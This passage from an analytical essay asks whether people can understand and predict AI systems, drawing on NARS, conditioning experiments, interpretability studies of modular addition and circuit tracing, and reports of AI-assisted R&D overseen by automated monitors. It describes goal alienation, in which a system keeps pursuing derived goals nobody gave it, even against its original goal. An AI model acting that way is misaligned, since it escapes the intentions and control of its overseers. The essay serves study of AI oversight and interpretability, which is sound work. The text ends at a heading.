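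So a user in a hurry may get 0.79 or 0.55, depending on which belief A happens to select first. If the belief about birds has three times the priority of the belief about wings, A will select it first about three times as often. But recent questions about aeroplane wings would raise the priority of "wing", making 0.55 more likely. By the time the user repeats the question, A may have found the second path as well and report 0.76.

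A sample run in *Inference Rules* shows how much timing can matter with only three beliefs. Wang entered "a → b" with truth value (1.00, 0.60), "b → c" with (1.00, 0.30) and "a → c" with (0.00, 0.80). The first two together support "a → c", but the direct evidence is against it. The program resolved the conflict by raising the frequency of "a → c" slightly, to 0.05, and lowering "b → c" to 0.47 and "a → b" to 0.86. The premise with less evidence changed more. The deduction rule gives the indirect support for "a → c" a confidence of 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, and pooling that with the direct evidence produces exactly the printed result.

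The time stamps in this run show that the program revised "a → c" at step 2, "b → c" at step 13 and "a → b" only at step 58. Wang asked his questions at step 100. If he had asked at step 20, the program would probably have given "a → b" its old frequency of 1.00. A person can know the rules and every input and still have no quick way to predict when each revision will come.

In *Self in NARS*, Wang, Li and Hammer conclude that the processing of a task is usually "neither predictable nor repeatable accurately". *From operant learning to arbitrarily applicable relational responding* (Johansson and Hammer, 2026) goes further and calls it non-deterministic. That seems too strong for a program that runs on one ordinary processor. The 2020 design recommends running NARS as a single sequence of steps so that its developers can repeat a run exactly, given the same initial memory and the same complete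 experience. Debugging would otherwise be even harder. The probabilities in the cycle need not involve real chance, because the sequence of random choices can be fixed in advance.

But a user would find it very hard to arrange such a repetition, because the intervals between inputs are part of NARS's experience. Even asking the same question a little later makes a difference. Developers who run a copy to predict the original, like the engineer with the neural network, would also have to reproduce these intervals.

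Wang's first premise, that the builders understand the design, is more secure for the rules of inference than for the rules of attention, which determine the path the reasoning takes. The rules of attention are also much of the reason answers are hard to foresee. *Memory and Control* describes this part of the design as less mature than the logic. The report on the 2020 design proposes several formulas for adjusting priorities as provisional choices that may need revising after tests, and it maintains that no formula could be best in all possible futures. The builders know what each formula does, since they wrote it, but it is less clear that they know how all the formulas will behave together over a long run.

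### Goals that outlive their purpose

NARS can also acquire goals that nobody gave it. In one demonstration in *Self in NARS*, the experimenters told the program that Michael sold a car, and then that Michael got rich. From this single sequence, it formed the belief that anyone who sells a car then gets rich, with frequency 1.00 and confidence 0.31. They then gave it the goal of being rich, and it derived the goal of selling a car, with a strength of (1.00, 0.28). The second number is 0.31 multiplied by 0.9, the default confidence of a goal that a user enters.

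This is bad reasoning about money, as Wang and his co-authors more or less admit. The program treated one event following another as evidence that the first caused the second. It would correct the mistake only after being given examples of people who sold their cars and stayed poor.

The program doesn't act on such an idea immediately. According to Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, a newly derived goal first raises the *desire-value* of the corresponding statement (here, that the system sells a car). Other goals may lower that value, for example if the system needs the car for work. The value must become high enough before a decision rule turns the statement into a goal that the system pursues.

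After that, the new goal doesn't depend on the old one. If the user withdraws the goal of being rich, or the system becomes rich in some other way, the goal of selling cars can stay in memory and keep competing for attention. It can also harm the goal it came from. If the system earns its money by driving, selling the car will make it poorer.

Wang calls this *goal alienation*. He generalises it from functional autonomy, the psychologist Gordon Allport's 1937 term for when a motive that began as a means to something else continues on its own. Wang does not regard alienation as simply a fault, since his examples include people who enjoy music or games for their own sake, whatever purpose these once served, and successful scientists and athletes who no longer need money or fame to motivate them.

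Wang also thinks goal alienation is unavoidable. A system short of time and memory can't keep track of where all its goals came from and check each one whenever it acts. It also can't assume a goal is useless just because the original reason for it has gone, since another goal may need it now or later. A designer could let the system adopt only goals it can prove consistent with the original ones, but Wang believes this would produce a conventional computer that does literally what people ask, and that to ban goal alienation "means to ban intelligence all together".

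That conclusion seems stronger than his argument supports. He gives good reasons why a system can't check every derived goal against all of its ancestors, but a builder might be content to keep the connection for the few goals that matter most. NARS already keeps some records of this kind. It stores a list of supporting inputs with each belief, so as not to count the same evidence twice, and it can record which task it derived from which. Using such records to reconsider a goal when its parent disappears would take some resources and probably make the system less flexible, but Wang does not show that the system would lose all its intelligence.

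Alienation seriously limits how well anyone can predict a system from its initial goals. Two copies of NARS might both start with the goal of being rich, but one has been told about Michael and his car, and the other about a woman who opened a bakery and became rich. The first may go on to derive goals about finding buyers, and the second about finding flour and premises. Each new goal depends on the current one and on whichever belief the program selects, so the two copies will tend to move further apart. The original goal may eventually have little influence on either. NARS also has no supreme goal that would keep the others consistent with it. Even the built-in measures of how the system is doing, such as satisfaction, compete with its other goals on equal terms.

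A forecaster would do better with a list of the system's current goals, beliefs and priorities, but these are learned rather than part of its design. From the design, she can make only fairly general forecasts, such as that the system will tend to pursue whatever its experience has connected with its existing goals, and that some of those pursuits will outlast their usefulness. *A General Theory of Intelligence* argues that this doesn't put the system beyond control, since every alienated goal still came from a particular goal and a particular belief. People can therefore explain such a goal afterwards if the records survive, but they can't use this to predict which goal the system will have next.

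### Conditioning experiments

The psychologist Robert Johansson has tested NARS much as other psychologists test rats. His experiments concern *operant conditioning*, in which an animal changes its behaviour because of its consequences, as when a rat learns to press a lever that delivers water. In *Machine Psychology*, Johansson (2024) used OpenNARS for Applications, a version designed for practical uses such as robotics.

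On each trial of the simplest task, Johansson told the program that a meaningless symbol, A1, was on the left and another, A2, on the right, or the other way round. He then gave it an arbitrary goal, called G. The program could choose "left" or "right". If it chose the side with A1, he told it that G had happened, and if not, that G hadn't. The program had no relevant beliefs at first, so it tried actions at random. Trials came in blocks of twelve, and Johansson gave no feedback before training or in the final tests.

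In the second task he reversed the correct choice halfway through. In the third, the correct choice depended on which symbol was shown as a sample. B1 was correct if the sample was A1, and B2 was correct if it was A2.

| Task | Before training | During training | Tests without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the side with A1 | 0% to 50% correct in three blocks | 100% by the second of three blocks | 100% in three blocks |
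| Choose A1, then A2 after the reversal | Under 25% in two blocks | 100% after two of four blocks; after the reversal, 75% in the last of four | 100% in two blocks; after the reversal, 91.7% in two |
| Choose B1 or B2 according to the sample | No learning in three blocks | Over 75% after two of six blocks | 100% in three blocks |

Because the program's beliefs are readable, Johansson could explain how it adapted to the reversal. It had learned that going left when A1 was on the left would lead to G, with frequency 0.98 and confidence 0.41. One failure gave it contrary evidence of (0.00, 0.19), and the revision rule combined this with the old belief to give (0.74, 0.48). The frequency fell because the new evidence was unfavourable, and the confidence rose because there was more evidence in total. Anyone can reproduce these values, apart from rounding, from the definitions of frequency and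 confidence. After enough such failures, the program went back to trying actions at random and so discovered the new rule.

The program's design also explains a typical early mistake in the third task. Suppose the sample was A1, B1 was on the right, and the program happened to go right. It then formed the correct rule, which mentions both symbols, with confidence 0.15. It also formed two simpler rules, to go right whenever B1 is on the right (0.21) and to go right whenever the sample is A1 (0.16). If the sample on the next trial was again A1 but B1 was on the left, the rule about the sample still applied, so the program went right and was wrong. Only repeated failures weakened the simpler rules enough for the program to follow the correct one. Someone who knew how the program assigns confidence could have predicted this stage, but not which wrong choices the program would make.

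These results fit Wang's claim that experience can change behaviour while the rules stay the same. They are much weaker evidence that a NARS is hard to predict, which Johansson wasn't trying to show. By the final tests of the first and third tasks, an observer could have predicted every response without knowing anything about NARS, just as the child in the earlier example can train a dog without a theory of dogs. Most of the hard-to-predict responses came while the program was still trying actions at random or relearning after the reversal.

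Johansson's version of NARS also leaves out much of what makes the path of reasoning vary. Its control depends more on incoming events, and it replaces the standard cycle's probabilistic selection with a priority queue. Johansson switched off all reasoning except the part that connects events with actions. He gives a percentage for each block but no spread across repeated runs. To find out how much copies of one design come to differ, somebody would have to train many of them on different histories and give them all the same questions.

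Later experiments use harder tasks. Johansson and Hammer, reviewing their own research programme, report that NARS learned to match identical symbols and then matched symbols that were new to it. It also learned to treat symbols with the same consequences as interchangeable, and applied what it learned about one to another. An extended version could learn a relation in one direction and derive the reverse. In *Modeling arbitrarily applicable relational responding with the non-axiomatic reasoning system*, the program formed a rule after just one rewarded choice, with frequency 1 but a confidence of only 0.19.

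These tasks are all small. Johansson's longest experiment in 2024 had 168 trials, two possible actions and a handful of symbols, and he could list every rule the program needed to learn. So the experiments can't show that NARS would stay as open to inspection at the scale of a general AI. With millions of beliefs, each one would still be a readable sentence with two numbers attached, but nobody could read them all, and an answer might depend on thousands of them and on the order in which the program selected them. It might be possible to write tools that pick out the few beliefs that mattered most to a particular answer, but only a much larger system could show whether those few would be enough to explain it.

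## Whether knowing the design is enough to understand the system

Wang's confidence that a general AI will stay comprehensible does not depend on anyone reading its millions of beliefs. It comes from an argument about how systems improve. In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, he and his co-authors write S(t) for a system's ability to solve problems at time t and S′(t) for the speed at which that ability is growing. They then distinguish four types of system:

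- A *B-type* system never improves, so S′(t) = 0. Traditional computer programs belong here.
- A *P-type* system improves towards a ceiling, so S′(t) shrinks towards zero. The authors put most machine-learning algorithms here.
- A *G-type* system improves at a steady rate with no ceiling, so S′(t) is a positive constant. They put NARS here.
- In an *R-type* system, S(t) and S′(t) both grow exponentially. They think nobody can actually build one.

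They regard S′(t), the speed of learning, as the proper measure of intelligence. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but never gets better at anything. Some invented scores show how far ability and learning can come apart:

| Time t | B: 20 | P: 40(1 − e^(−t)) | G: 2t | R: e^(t/10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 38 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | 120 | 403 |

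Each type has the highest score once. The P-type learns faster than the G-type only until about t = 3, and the R-type learns more slowly than the G-type only until about t = 30. The essential difference between the types appears only in the long run, so someone who has watched a system for a limited time may not be able to tell its type.

Wang and his co-authors concede that people could not understand an R-type machine, but a G-type system stays comprehensible however high its score, because its designer's specification still holds. They hypothesize that intelligence itself has an upper limit not much above the human level. Roundness has a similar limit, in that potatoes can be more or less round but nothing is rounder than a perfect sphere. Wang and his co-authors admit they can't rule out a completely different way of thinking that would be better at adapting.

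In this argument, people can understand the system because its design is fixed, and the shape of its growth curve matters rather little. If an engineer moved a G-type system to a computer twice as fast every year, its score would probably rise faster and faster, but she would understand it as well as before. Another system might rewrite its own learning procedure every week, and people might lose track of how it worked, even though it improved only at a steady pace. Whether people will understand a general AI depends on whether its design stays fixed and on how much they learn by knowing that design, so measurements of growth can't settle the question.

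### Do builders have to understand what they build?

Wang, Liu and Dougherty say that developing an AGI requires "a reasonably good understanding of the general mechanism of intelligence". They assume this more than they argue for it, and it isn't true of inventions in general. Bakers made good bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and Turing expected to find his child machine partly by experiment. Wang answers that trying out many designs usually takes too many resources, but this applies best to a blind search.

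Neural networks are a harder case because their builders choose the training procedure, often for good reasons, rather than searching blindly. Yet when a network gains a new ability, they often can't explain how it works.

Wang replies that such networks are not general intelligence in his sense. In 2018, he and his co-authors complained that "machine learning" had come to mean approximating functions with statistics, which covers only P-type systems, and that mainstream AI looked for a separate solution to each specific problem. That was a fair description of much of the field at the time.

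It fits the systems of 2026 less well, because it is hard to name the one specific problem that a program like Claude solves. *When AI builds itself*, released in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, describes an upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, although the exact figure deserves some caution because another copy of Claude judged the successes.

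Wang can still exclude a released language model without changing his definition. He has long required a general AI to keep learning as it works, and the weights of a released model normally stay fixed. Apart from what the model picks up during a conversation, its S′(t) is zero, so by Wang's measure it has hardly any intelligence, whatever it can do. Many people will find this strange, but it follows from a standard he set before these models existed.

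The exclusion removes a counterexample to the premise but doesn't support it. Continual learning doesn't imply that the builders understand the learner. Suppose that, after many failed attempts, engineers found a way to update a language model's weights continually while people used it, but couldn't explain why this method worked. Wang would have to either admit that people had built a general AI without understanding it or argue that their lack of understanding meant it wasn't general. The second answer would make the premise true by definition, so nobody could use it to reassure people about an actual machine.

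### Understanding the recipe instead of the weights

Another defence of the premise does not exclude neural networks. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that a program that learns to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines of code, and that students can learn what the lines do and why. After training, the network has millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them all, but Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how the network works. They conclude that, at least for now, we understand a network best through its architecture, its objective (the loss that training reduces) and its learning rule.

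They think people can meaningfully understand something only if it has a compact description that people can pass on to each other and use to make variants. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. If a game of Go has 800 moves with 100 possibilities each, there are 100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games, and a piece of advice that rules out half of them still leaves about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷. Writers of Go manuals have long tried to reduce good play to a few rules, largely without success. However many rules a player learns, the remaining ones still matter.

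The everyday world seems to be more like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song is about red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them must store them. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and know many such facts about each. Lillicrap and Kording therefore expect any system with broad human-like abilities to be hard to describe briefly, because most of what it needs comes from a world that has no short description.

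A hundred lines of code take up about 5 kilobytes, while ten million weights at four bytes each take up 40 megabytes, roughly 8,000 times as much. Some of those weights are redundant, but Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers trying to shrink networks for one standard image-recognition test could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which is still far more than anyone can think about.

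Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains can be understood through an intermediate description, like the temperature and pressure of a gas, which let physicists ignore the individual molecules. The molecules of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and keep effects of experience that go back to birth. The same reasons apply to trained networks. Lillicrap and Kording allow that a rough summary could still help to predict something simple, such as eye movements, but they doubt that a short summary could do what the whole system does.

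Lillicrap and Kording's conclusion is close to Wang's, although they reach it from networks he doesn't count as intelligent. Knowing the recipe also helps in practice. An engineer who sees that learning has stalled can look at the size of the adjustments in each layer and change the step size, and someone who knows the recipe can adapt it to a new task, which is hardly possible with the weights alone. But the recipe alone doesn't determine the result. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), which uses networks to study the brain, treats the training data as a separate factor from the architecture, objective and learning rule. The same hundred lines of code will produce a different network from photographs of dogs than from X-rays of lungs. Lillicrap and Kording accept that the data matters, and say that nobody could take it in as a whole even if somebody read out every label.

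### What the recipe leaves open

Knowing the design may not be enough, because two networks from the same recipe could work in very different ways. Suppose a network has learned to add numbers of up to three digits. It may have memorised a huge number of sums, or it may have found a way of adding column by column and carrying. Either method would achieve a low loss on the training examples, so we can't tell from the recipe which one training will produce. If somebody then enters two six-digit numbers, the memorised sums are useless, but carrying could still give the right answer. Anyone deciding how far to trust the network therefore needs to know which method it uses.

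Lillicrap and Kording more or less grant this when they say they can't tell how a trained network chooses one Go move over another. They argue that nobody should expect a short answer, but their argument applies to a working model of everything the network does, not necessarily to each part. They note that people are good at modelling simple domains, such as the reflex that moves our eyes to compensate when we turn our heads. Addition is simple too. A large network could contain a compact method for adding among an enormous number of facts about balloons, and someone could understand the method without understanding the rest.

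So their case against understanding what a network has learned is weaker than their case for understanding the recipe used to train it. They also say people may one day find a useful language for describing trained networks, and since 2019 researchers have identified some of the methods these networks use. But even if that work had found nothing, the objection would still hold, because knowing how a network learned is different from knowing what it learned to do.

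### Learning inside the prompt

The line between design and learned content is less clear when the learned content includes a way of learning. If a user types "3 → 7, 5 → 11, 10 → 21, 8 →" into a language model, it will usually continue with 17. The examples show the rule, double the number and add one, so the model doesn't need to have stored it. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. It doesn't change any weights, and the effect disappears when the conversation ends, unless someone supplies the examples again.

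It may seem puzzling that a program can learn without changing. A small calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose the prompt contains pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and then a new number x. An ordinary learning program might try the formula y = wx, start with w = 0 and measure the error as

L = ½ Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)²

At w = 0 the slope ∂L/∂w is −Σ xᵢyᵢ, so one training step of size η changes w to η Σ xᵢyᵢ. The program's prediction for the new number is then

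y = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

The adjustable number w no longer appears, which leaves a fixed calculation that multiplies each earlier x by the new one, multiplies that product by the corresponding y, and adds up these values. Language models contain *attention* layers, which combine earlier items in a passage according to how well they match the current one. A simplified attention layer can do exactly the calculation above, so a network with fixed weights can do what a training step would have done.

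Whether a particular network does this is a matter for experiment, since other procedures can also handle such prompts. Suppose a researcher trains a small network on many problems of this kind, then shows it the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 6) and asks for the answer at x = 3. Different procedures give different answers:

| Procedure | Answer for x = 3 |
|---|---|
| One training step with η = 0.1 | 4.2 |
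| Copy the answer from the nearest example | 6 |
| Average the ratios y/x and multiply by x | 7.5 |
| Find the straight line through zero with the least squared error | 8.4 |

An answer near 8.4 would count against copying, but it wouldn't show whether the network finds the best line or takes one training step with η = 0.2, because both give 8.4. To tell them apart, she could use the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6) and ask about x = 2, where the best line gives 4 and the training step gives 8. After enough prompts, she might know fairly well which procedure the network's answers follow, but she would still have to look inside the network to find out how it carries out that procedure.

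The developers of a language model don't write the procedure by which the trained model works out a rule from three examples in a prompt. This is a problem for Wang's first two premises, that the builders understand the design and that the design stays fixed. If the procedure is part of the design, the builders didn't specify it and don't necessarily understand it. If it is part of the learned content, the design did stay fixed, but people can't tell from the design how the system handles a new problem, which is what Wang says they will understand. He and his co-authors accept that one system may learn what another has built in, but they don't seem to notice how much this weakens the claim that people will understand the built-in part.

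Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, considers "learning" the wrong word here, because nothing in the system changes permanently and the ability comes from patterns in a vast amount of training data. Wang could say the same. But this dispute is partly about a word, and nobody wrote the procedure down, yet it affects the user's answer whatever it is called.

### Are only present techniques incomprehensible?

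Erden explains why trained networks are so hard to read. A network usually has many more weights than its task needs, because the training method works by small adjustments and can get stuck without the extra weights. Each unit responds in a complicated way to hundreds or thousands of others. The network also has little of the internal structure that engineers use to divide a machine into parts. None of this follows from the nature of learning or intelligence, and Erden sees "no intrinsic reason" why AI has to be like this.

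Erden proposes an alternative based on how organisms develop. When biologists changed where a gene called *Eyeless* was active in a fruit fly, an eye-like structure with light-sensitive cells grew on its wing, although the fly couldn't see with it. The fly already had instructions for making eyes, and a small change switched them on in a new place. Erden wants AI systems to store skills as separate parts in the same way. They would learn mostly by changing which parts they use and when, and would grow new parts only where needed. People could then examine one part at a time.

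This would also deal with a fault that Erden considers just as serious. When engineers train a network on a new task without repeating the old one, the adjustments improve only the new task and can destroy what the network learned before. The simplest remedy is to keep mixing in old examples, but the store of examples grows as long as the system keeps learning. If new learning left the old parts unchanged, a system could keep learning and remain readable, which is roughly what Wang hopes for.

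The evidence for this is thin so far. Erden relies mostly on the comparison with biology and on a few early systems. NARS is probably better evidence for the basic point, since it learns from experience and still stores its beliefs as readable sentences. It shows, though only on small tasks, that a learning system doesn't have to be obscure.

Even if Erden is right, Lillicrap and Kording's problem remains. A system may be hard to understand because its parts are unreadable or because it has too many of them. Dividing it into modules could solve the first problem, but the system would still have to store everything it knows, including facts about balloons. An encyclopaedia is much easier to use than the same pages in random order, but it's no shorter. A modular AI would probably let an engineer look up why it made a particular decision, which would be very useful, without letting her understand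 everything it had learned.

Erden also separates accelerating improvement from incomprehensibility. Wang thinks accelerating improvement would make a machine incomprehensible, and rejects the possibility of such a machine. Erden thinks AI with a clear structure could improve itself faster and faster by building new skills out of old ones, and expects this to lead to a singularity. By that Erden means extremely rapid technological progress, not a point beyond which nobody can understand the machines.

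### AI systems that help to design their successors

Wang's second premise is that the design stays fixed while the system's ability grows. In a commercial laboratory, this is true of at most one model at a time. Developers soon replace each model with another whose design may differ, and they increasingly use the old model to help produce the new one.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. These are the company's own counts, and they cover all kinds of code. Much of it has nothing to do with how the next model learns, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that Claude wrote 80% of that model's design.

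The same publication reports that Anthropic's staff do not fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, which they judge partly by whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. Many of them thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. But people can't review the code as fast as Claude produces it, so human review has become a bottleneck, and another copy of Claude now checks every proposed change. One employee wrote that on bad days, when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is a single remark, not a measurement, but it describes quite well how losing track of a design would feel.

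Claude has also designed experiments. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents (copies of the model that work on their own for long periods) to research whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing. Humans chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Still, this weakens Wang's practical objection that trying many designs is too costly and risky, since a failed experiment on a small model costs a few dollars and harms nobody.

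In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and it did not work without them in any area. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Automatic monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people.

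Anthropic compiled these figures from its own work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to assess AI's work carries a risk. Experts also disagree about how significant such automation is. *When AI Builds AI*, from a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, records that some participants saw AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools, while others took seriously the possibility of a dramatic acceleration.

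METR, an outside organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found some evidence of acceleration when it studied Anthropic's internal data in the autumn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its conclusion as progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the increase probably due to AI. This is closer to what Wang said he hadn't seen than anything he had to consider in 2018. He could fairly reply that it is not an R-type system, because he asked for evidence of a single system that improves itself exponentially, and this is a company of people and machines that has sped up once.

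None of this shows that people have already stopped understanding the designs. Programmers have relied for decades on compilers, which turn readable code into machine instructions that almost nobody checks, and they still understand their programs at the level they write them. Anthropic's researchers may likewise understand the architecture and learning rule of the next Claude while knowing little about the tools around it. In Creel's terms, they would keep functional transparency but lose some structural transparency, so they would be worse at noticing when the code doesn't match the design.

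The problem would be more serious if an AI system discovered a new learning rule on its own, because its design would no longer be fixed. People might still understand the rule, because understanding an idea is often much easier than having it, just as many people can follow a proof they could never have found. If the rule fitted into a hundred lines, researchers could read it, test it and teach it to students. This seems a better reason for optimism than Wang's, since it doesn't require the design to stay the same. But the rule might not be short, and a company in a hurry might use it before anyone has taken the time to understand it.

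Even if Wang is right that the builders of a general AI will understand it, people outside the company may still have to rely on what the builders tell them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to interpret it.

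## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers in *interpretability* try to find out what the internal states of trained networks represent and do. Companies can withhold their records, but anyone can train a small network and examine it. Some of the networks researchers understand best add numbers. The correct sums are known, so the only open question is how the network reaches them.

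### A network that adds on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to do addition modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. The network soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest, as if it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer the other sums correctly too, and before long it got nearly all of them right. Researchers call this late and sudden improvement *grokking*.

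So the network had found a method, and Nanda and colleagues worked out what it was from the weights. The network treats each number as an angle, which is easier to follow on an ordinary clock with 12 hours. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

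sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 8 and 6, the first formula gives (−0.50)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.50, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.50)(0) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the angle for 2 o'clock, which is six hours after 8 o'clock.

The network then scores every possible answer by cos(A + B − C), where C is the angle of that answer. The right answer scores 1. But 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock both score 0.87, and on a clock with 113 hours the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, which is hardly different from 1. The network gets round this by using several clock hands that turn at different speeds, and adding up the scores. With a second hand that moves 150 degrees for every hour, the totals on the small clock are:

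| Hours away from the right answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The trained network used five speeds, at which the hand makes 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 full turns in 113 hours. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, the highest-scoring wrong answer scores half as much, and an answer that is wrong by one scores about −2.

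This explanation could easily be wrong, so Nanda and colleagues tested it by altering the network. In its middle layer, 433 of the 512 units closely followed a formula in the sines and cosines of a single speed. Replacing the output of each of these units with its formula raised the loss (the network's error) by only 3%, and the network still got the same sums right. When the researchers deleted everything from the final scores except the five speeds, the loss fell by 70%. Deleting any one of the five raised the loss a lot. They also found ten directions in the units' activity, a sine and a cosine for each speed, that carried the answer. With those ten removed, the network did worse than it would have by giving every answer the same probability.

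This is about as good as an explanation of learned content gets. It identifies what the network computes and where, and it passed tests it could have failed. But the network's behaviour was already easy to predict, since anyone who can add on a clock knows what a network that adds correctly will answer. The explanation adds a reason to expect right answers to sums nobody has tried.

It also showed that the trigonometric method grew gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on the unused sums stayed flat. Performance jumped afterwards, as a standard penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised. The jump would have surprised anyone who looked only at the network's answers. However, the researchers could measure the method's growth only because they had learned from the finished network which five speeds to look for. They say they have no general way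 to predict when such a jump will come.

### A similar network with another method

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this trigonometric procedure the Clock method, and reports that networks with a very similar structure often use a different one, the Pizza method. The Pizza method finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face instead of adding their angles. For 8 and 6, which add up to 2 on a clock, that point lies in the direction of 7 o'clock. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it lies at 1 o'clock. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its halfway point on the straight line from 1 to 7, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the point is on.

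The method has a weak spot, as the horizontal position of the halfway point shows:

½(cos A + cos B) = cos((A − B)/2) × cos((A + B)/2)

The vertical position has the same first factor. The second factor contains the sum, which the network needs, but the first factor shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the clock. It is 0.87 for 8 and 6, but zero for 10 and 4, which also add up to 2. The halfway point between 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, which is on every line and so doesn't identify the answer. The network has to rely on other speeds, at which those two numbers are not opposite each other.

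Varying model width and attention strength made the networks switch sharply from one method to the other. The networks also often ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method side by side. One recipe can therefore produce different methods in practice, not just in theory. Engineers could make a modest change to a design they understood perfectly, get the same answers as before, and not realise that the network now reached them by a different method.

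*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these are not really different methods, because both carry out one abstract algorithm despite their low-level differences. Both sides could be right, since two procedures may be the same in outline and differ in detail. The outline is probably enough for someone who wants to know why networks can learn modular addition at all, but explaining why a half-trained network keeps getting 10 + 4 wrong requires the detail.

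### Tracing one answer through a language model

Nobody has an account this complete of a language model, partly because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers suspect that the model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units.

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way around this. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which goes roughly as follows:

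1. They train a second program to imitate the model's ordinary units using a much larger number of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. The training penalises poor imitation and also penalises having many features active. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, the largest version had 30 million features, with about 235 active for each word or part of a word.
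2. They run the model on one particular text. Wherever the imitation is off, they add a correction, so that for this text the substitute gives exactly the model's output. They also copy the model's attention patterns, meaning which earlier words it draws on at each point.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection. The result is a graph of influences that runs from the words of the text to the next word of the output.
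4. They cut the graph down to its most influential parts, because even a short text can produce millions of connections. They typically remove about nine features in ten and lose about a fifth of what the graph explained. Then somebody looks at the texts that activate each remaining feature, gives it a label, and groups it with similar ones.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or exchange a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph implies.

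To illustrate step 3 with invented numbers, suppose a feature for "Texas" has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so it contributes 2 to that feature. If a feature for "capital" contributes 1.5 and a direct connection from "Dallas" contributes 0.5, the total is 4, and "Texas" accounts for half of it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to almost exactly this case. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have got from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The graph contained both a shortcut from Dallas to Austin and the two-step route. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, which they had found using a question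 about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

This explains a single output by identifying a fact that the answer depended on, and the exchange shows that a different fact would have led to a different answer. The rejected loan applicant in the earlier example wanted this kind of explanation. But it lacks the general law that Hempel's standard requires. We can't tell from it when the model will use two steps and when it will take the shortcut, so it is little help in predicting the answer to the next question.

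### How Claude adds 36 and 59

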